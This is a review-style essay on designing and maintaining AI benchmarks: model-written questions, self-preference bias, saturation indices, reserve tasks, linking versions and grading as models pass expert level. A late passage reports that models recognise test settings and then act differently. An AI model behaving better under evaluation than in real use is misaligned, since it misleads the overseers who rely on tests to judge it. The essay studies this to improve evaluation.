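In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how well models design tests. They summarised the topics of four human-made benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Six models then wrote questions on these topics to fixed quotas for difficulty and format. Two more models also wrote questions for the English computer science set. A panel of at least ten models answered the questions. Automatic checks removed about 11% of the 16,669 questions because they were ambiguous, had the wrong answer marked as correct or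 were otherwise unusable.

For each remaining question with a definite answer, the researchers measured whether the models that got it right also did well overall. They call this discrimination. A value of 0 means the question doesn't help separate strong models from weak ones, and higher values are better.

| Writer | Average discrimination | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.301 | 3.5% |
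| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.205 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.213 | 7.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.241 | 10.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 0.209 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.189 | 14.1% |

The correlation between skill at answering questions and skill at designing them was only about 0.37, and the correlation between the share of invalid questions and discrimination was about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that designing tests is a separate skill and that many apparently hard tests are hard because they are faulty. Both conclusions are plausible, but the evidence is thin. The −0.62 comes from the six models in the table, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.38. Without GPT-5 mini, the correlation shrinks to about −0.15. The 0.37 is just as uncertain if it comes from the same six models.

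The ranking also changes with the subject. Qwen3-Next comes last on both measures in the table but wrote the most discriminating Chinese-language computer science questions. Most of the questions were easy. On the English computer science set, the panel answered between 85% and 91% of each writer's questions correctly. The human check of question quality is largely inconclusive. Two people reviewed about 150 questions and reported fatal flaws in 3.4%, but they agreed poorly about which questions were flawed or ambiguous.

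The contrast was sharper in an unrelated project by a single researcher, also called *BenchBench* (2026), where GPT-5.2 was the only model that wrote tests both solvable and challenging for leading models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are better at solving such tasks, but the tests they wrote were too easy or impossible. Until someone repeats these experiments with many more models writing the tests, a designer should try several models and compare their questions instead of assuming that the strongest one will write the best test.

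### Shared mistakes and familiar ideas

Yuan and colleagues show that a fixed share of faulty questions doesn't affect the statistical significance of an observed gap between two models. This holds only if both models do equally well on the faulty questions. Suppose 7.5% of the answers in the key are wrong, and that a model related to the one that wrote the questions makes the same mistake on half of them, while an unrelated model never does. The related model then gains almost 4 points from matching wrong answers.

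Mistakes shared by models from different developers may also have affected Xiong and colleagues' geography benchmark. Human reviewers rejected seven of the 200 answers (3.5%), yet GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each scored 98.5%. Unless the researchers corrected the answers before scoring, each model must have agreed with at least four of the seven rejected answers. The reviewers may have been wrong about some of these.

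*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that model-made machine translation tests systematically favour the model that made them. Writing the test and grading the answers each contribute to this bias, which is stronger when the same model does both. The evidence from multiple-choice tests is mixed. On Zheng and colleagues' English computer science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions written by their own family than on the rest, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower.

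Such gaps are hard to interpret because Claude may have written harder questions. A designer can correct for this by subtracting the gap that unrelated models show on the same two groups of questions. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo on questions that GPT-4 Turbo had written, and that the two model families ranked in the same order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions. Using models from several developers to write the questions is still a sensible precaution.

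Models also tend to write about familiar things. Li and colleagues noticed that their question-writing model kept proposing well-known topics, so they gave it feedback about difficulty. Yuan and colleagues succeeded in varying the wording of BenchMaker's questions, but this alone did not broaden the range of knowledge the questions tested. FLAME spreads its questions almost evenly over the textbook's chapters, but only because the system goes through them one by one. A model's ideas are also harder to keep secret than a person's, because anyone with access to the same model can ask it for similar questions.

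These problems get worse when a model writes tests for its successors. If the older model has a misconception, the answer key will contain it, and a successor without it will lose points for answering correctly. The developer may also have used the older model to write practice problems for the successor, so the successor may have been trained on problems in the same style as the test. A designer can reduce these risks by using planted solutions or mechanical verifiers, which don't depend on the older model's answers.

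### What people still do

Every one of these systems leaves some of the work to people, although the amount varies.

| System | Work left to people |
|---|---|
| AutoBencher | Choose the subjects and formulas, judge which mathematics topics matter, check the answers |
| BeTaL | Write the generator and its answer checker, define the settings, choose the target |
| BenchMaker | Describe the ability, check a sample of questions |
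| FLAME | Choose the textbooks, approve the list of skills, check the extracted text, solve a sample |
| Benchmark Agent | State the goal, review the items; other people labelled the original data |
| Benchmark Factory | Review the work at set points and deal with faults that the agent can't repair |

Li and colleagues consider human checks necessary even though they slow the process, and say that automatic benchmarks should supplement human-made ones, not replace them. Checking also accounts for most of the cost now. FLAME's experts spent 118 hours checking 290 questions, or about 24 minutes each. At almost any wage, that time costs far more than the $515 spent on generating all 1,854 questions. Checking every question at that rate would take about 740 hours.

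Checking a random sample takes much less work, but it only estimates the number of faults and leaves those outside the sample in place. At a fault rate of 1.5%, about 28 of FLAME's questions have wrong answers, and the experts found five in the two samples. They can look for more among the questions that strong models fail, but this misses questions where the models give the same wrong answer as the answer key. To find these, someone has to solve questions that every model appears to have answered correctly.

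## How long a benchmark stays useful, and when to replace it

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, examines how long benchmarks stay useful, using data on 60 text benchmarks. The data cover each benchmark's age, size, format, language and origin, and the scores of its five best models.

One study rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated.

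Several common precautions made no measurable difference to saturation. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Avoiding templates did not clearly help either. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, which probably explains the difference. Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than others of about the same age.

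### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with the index

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the first and fifth model divided by the standard error of that gap. If the five models have almost the same score, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

Suppose the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best scores 75% on a test of 500 items. The usual standard error of the gap is

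√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 500),

or 2.6 points. R is then 1.9 and S is about 0.03, which suggests very little saturation. But the study replaces the number of items with its square root, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. The square root of 500 is about 22, which raises the standard error to 12.5 points and S to about 0.85. The same scores on the same test now count as high saturation.

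Neither version works well for every test. If five equally good models made independent errors on 500 items, luck alone would typically put the first about 4.3 points ahead of the fifth. A 5-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and an index of 0.03 is misleadingly low. The square root corrects for this at 500 items but overcorrects for large tests. With 10,000 items, the usual standard error of a 5-point gap is 0.6 points, so the first model is almost certainly better than the fifth. The study's index would still be 0.49, which it classes as moderate saturation.

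When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead of its square root for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label on a five-step scale from very low to very high. The index is therefore useful for ranking benchmarks, but the count of 29 depends heavily on using the square root.

The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. LiveBench, which is updated regularly, gets 0.99 because its top five models are about 1 point apart, even though they score only around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since the models have not completed the task. Some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated in the same way. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) scores how well a benchmark distinguishes between models separately from how well it resists saturation. By its measures, the programming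 tests HumanEval and MBPP still distinguish between models to some extent but have little resistance to saturation left.

### How much weight the findings can bear

The finding about secrecy rests on four private benchmarks. If two of them were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%. Secrecy could therefore delay saturation considerably without the study detecting it. Secrecy is also mainly meant to stop leaks from raising scores, and the index doesn't measure whether it does.

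The effect of benchmark size is partly built into the index, because the formula includes the number of items. If the scores stay at 80% and 75%, going from 500 to 8,000 items lowers S from 0.85 to 0.53. Larger tests measure differences more precisely, but this is a statistical effect that applies to any benchmark.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is weaker than the headline suggests. Saturation affected 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age is more clearly associated with saturation in a regression, but the regression has nine kinds of predictor, which is a lot for 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks have also had more time to leak, developers have had more time to practise for them, and models have improved in the meantime. A correlation can't show which of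 these matters most.

The advantage of expert-made tests is also uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, as expert-made tests that remain unsaturated. But *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the latest models already scored over 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and that developers no longer reported results on it. The two papers may disagree because, once developers drop a benchmark, its published scores come mostly from older models, whose scores may still be far apart. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many score tables leave out new models. They also drew many of their benchmarks from developers' reports and required at least five appearances, so tests that saturated and disappeared quickly may be missing.

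### A plan made before release

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) did something similar for 142 questions about the rules Australian doctors must follow. Before running any model, Epstein set a threshold of 90% and planned to compare it with the 95% interval for the best model's accuracy. Models would fail if the whole interval was below the threshold and pass if the whole interval was above it. If the interval included the threshold, the test would need more questions.

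After seeing results, Epstein raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, because a one-in-ten error rate seemed too high for clinical rules. The reason is sensible, but readers can't easily trust a threshold that was changed after the results were known. The change made no difference here, because the best model scored 92.7% with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes both thresholds. At the same score, about 350 questions would have been enough to show that the model was below 95%.

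The size of a test should depend on the smallest difference the designer needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between scores of 80% and 75%, a test needs about 1,100 items if the two models' errors are independent, or about 650 if their results have a correlation of 0.4. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,900 items even with that correlation.

The designer should write more tasks than the first version needs and set some aside at random as a reserve. Random selection makes the two sets equally hard, apart from chance differences, so nobody has to write a matching set later. The designer can then check for a leak by comparing each new model's score on the tasks in use with its score on part of the reserve. With 650 tasks in use and 200 from the reserve, a gap between scores near 80% must exceed about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. Testing a commercial model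 sends those 200 tasks to its developer, so the next check on that developer's models needs new ones, and a reserve of 600 allows three checks per developer.

Epstein published 30 questions and held back the other 112. Models scored 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce, though Epstein doesn't consider this a real test of contamination. Holding tasks in reserve doesn't delay saturation, because the reserved tasks are no harder than the ones in use and a model that masters one set will master the other.

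Benchmarks need new tasks about as often as new models are released. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 1,696 questions about everyday life in Taiwan on which seven open models scored between 47% and 75% in August 2026. By mid-October, 22 of the 108 models they had tested scored above that range, and the best reached 92%. The test still distinguished between models across the full range of ability, but its stated difficulty was accurate for only about six weeks. That period was probably shorter because the original group included no commercial models, while the three highest scores came from Google's commercial Gemini models.

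Other benchmarks have lasted only slightly longer. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier, SWE-Bench Pro and ARC-AGI-3 all rose from low to near the maximum within 14 months. If a benchmark lasts nine months and its successor takes six months to build, work on the successor has to start within three months of the first benchmark's release.

Answers can also go out of date. Epstein's software regularly fetches the source of each question and checks that the quoted rule is still there. Even so, one answer followed an old guideline until it was corrected in October.

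The plan should say what the designer will do in each case:

- **The tasks have leaked.** Replace them with tasks from the reserve.
- **The best models are close to the highest honest score and the test can't separate them.** Write harder tasks, and keep the old ones as a check that later models haven't lost the ability.
- **Scores have stalled well below the ceiling.** Check the answer key and the scoring before writing anything new.

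A benchmark in a combined ranking can also be retired gradually. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) reduces a benchmark's weight towards zero as the best models' scores converge, while keeping its old results.

Making tasks longer doesn't always make them harder. Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with harder ones. In one old task, the model had to decide whether a logical expression was true. Longer expressions didn't lower its score, because it evaluated them with Python. The new version mixes in statements in ordinary language, which a single line of Python can't evaluate.

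### Comparing the old version with the new

Replacing a benchmark's tasks interrupts its record of progress. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, keeps old scores permanently but treats them as comparable only within the same version. *FutureBench* (2026) tests how models handle evidence that conflicts with what they know. It recommends running a fixed set of questions alongside each new set and reporting the two sets of results separately. Both approaches avoid false comparisons, but neither converts a score on the old version into a score on the new one.

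Converting scores between two versions of a benchmark requires anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that these can be items that appear in both versions or test-takers that take both. Suppose an older model scores 80% on the old version and 70% on the new one, and a newer model takes only the new version and scores 85%. Each extra point is harder to gain near the ceiling, so it is usually better to convert the odds of a correct answer than to add the 10-point difference. The older model's odds were 4 on the old version and 2.33 on the new, a ratio of 1.71. Multiplying the newer model's odds of 5.67 by 1.71 gives 9.7, or about 91% on the old version, whereas adding 10 points would give 95%.

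The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, applies the same idea to individual items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses it to place newly generated items on the same difficulty scale as a fixed set of anchor items. When the existing items become too easy for a model, the system can generate harder ones without starting a new scale.

Testing one model on both versions of a benchmark is not enough to convert scores reliably between them, because the versions can differ in more than overall difficulty. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the horizons of seven models that METR measured on two versions of its tasks. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as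 long on the new one (95% interval: just over 2 to 2.6), so no single conversion factor fits. Costa estimates that detecting a distortion half as large would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

If items used in both the old and new versions of a benchmark leak, newer models will do too well on them. This makes the newer models seem more able than they are and the new items seem harder than they are. Comparing the versions by testing the same models on both avoids this problem, provided those models haven't seen either version. But companies withdraw old models, so the designer should test the current ones on the new version as soon as it is ready.

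### When models reach expert level

As models improve, each benchmark lasts for less time and its successor costs more. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks but noted that the latest models failed relatively few of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the set nearly saturated and said that even longer tasks were necessary. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist time. This could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. The post warns that models might master such a test before it is finished. Timing people on only a random sample of the tasks would cost less but leave the length of the other tasks less certain.

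Models may also become more capable than the checkers that grade their answers. Huang and colleagues first used three model judges and accepted a question only if all three approved it. Two judges approved 99% and 92% of the questions they saw, while the third approved 36%, so acceptance depended almost entirely on the third. They then tested ten possible judges on questions with planted defects, and every competent judge caught all the defects. But planted defects are probably easier to find than real ones. A stricter test would use hard tasks whose answers a program can verify, and measure how often a judge agrees with the program without seeing its verdict. A judge that does badly on this test is unlikely to be reliable on tasks that no program can check.

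Tests of behaviour, such as whether a model respects a warning, have to be realistic as well as new, because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. Models can often recognise a test from its style, and The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* lists formatting and artificial web pages among the clues. OpenAI has found that each generation recognises tests more easily, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), so a scenario that seems realistic to one model may not to the next. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic is working on more realistic tests but considers its methods for measuring whether models recognise them imperfect. Designers therefore need to renew the setting of a behavioural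 test as well as its questions, and compare the results with ordinary use where they can.

The table lists suggestions for who should write and check tasks as models improve. These are judgements based on the evidence about human-written, generated and model-written tests, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

| Models' level | Can a program check the answers? | Who should write the tasks | Who should check them |
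|---|---|---|---|
| Below experts | Yes | Experts, with generators for extra instances | A program scores the answers, and experts solve a sample of the tasks |
| Below experts | No | Experts | Two experts who work independently, with models to flag possible faults |
| Near experts | Yes | Experts invent the kinds of task, and models write most of the instances | A program scores the answers, and experts check that it accepts good work and rejects bad work |
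| Near experts | No | Experts, preferably from unpublished work | Several experts, with models from different developers to raise objections |
| Above experts | Yes | Models, after people decide what to measure | A proof checker or program, while people check what it actually verifies |
| Above experts | No | Experts and models together, using planted solutions or questions that later events will settle | Expert teams check the parts they can, with help from models, and wait for real outcomes where possible |

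A model may be above expert level in algebra and below it in diagnosing a faulty cold store, so a designer should choose the row separately for each type of task. The last row offers the weakest check, because experts may miss an error in a long argument even if they can follow each step. Turning part of such a task into something a program can verify is usually worth the effort, as long as the rest still gets a separate score. Otherwise the benchmark will gradually measure only the parts that are easy to check.
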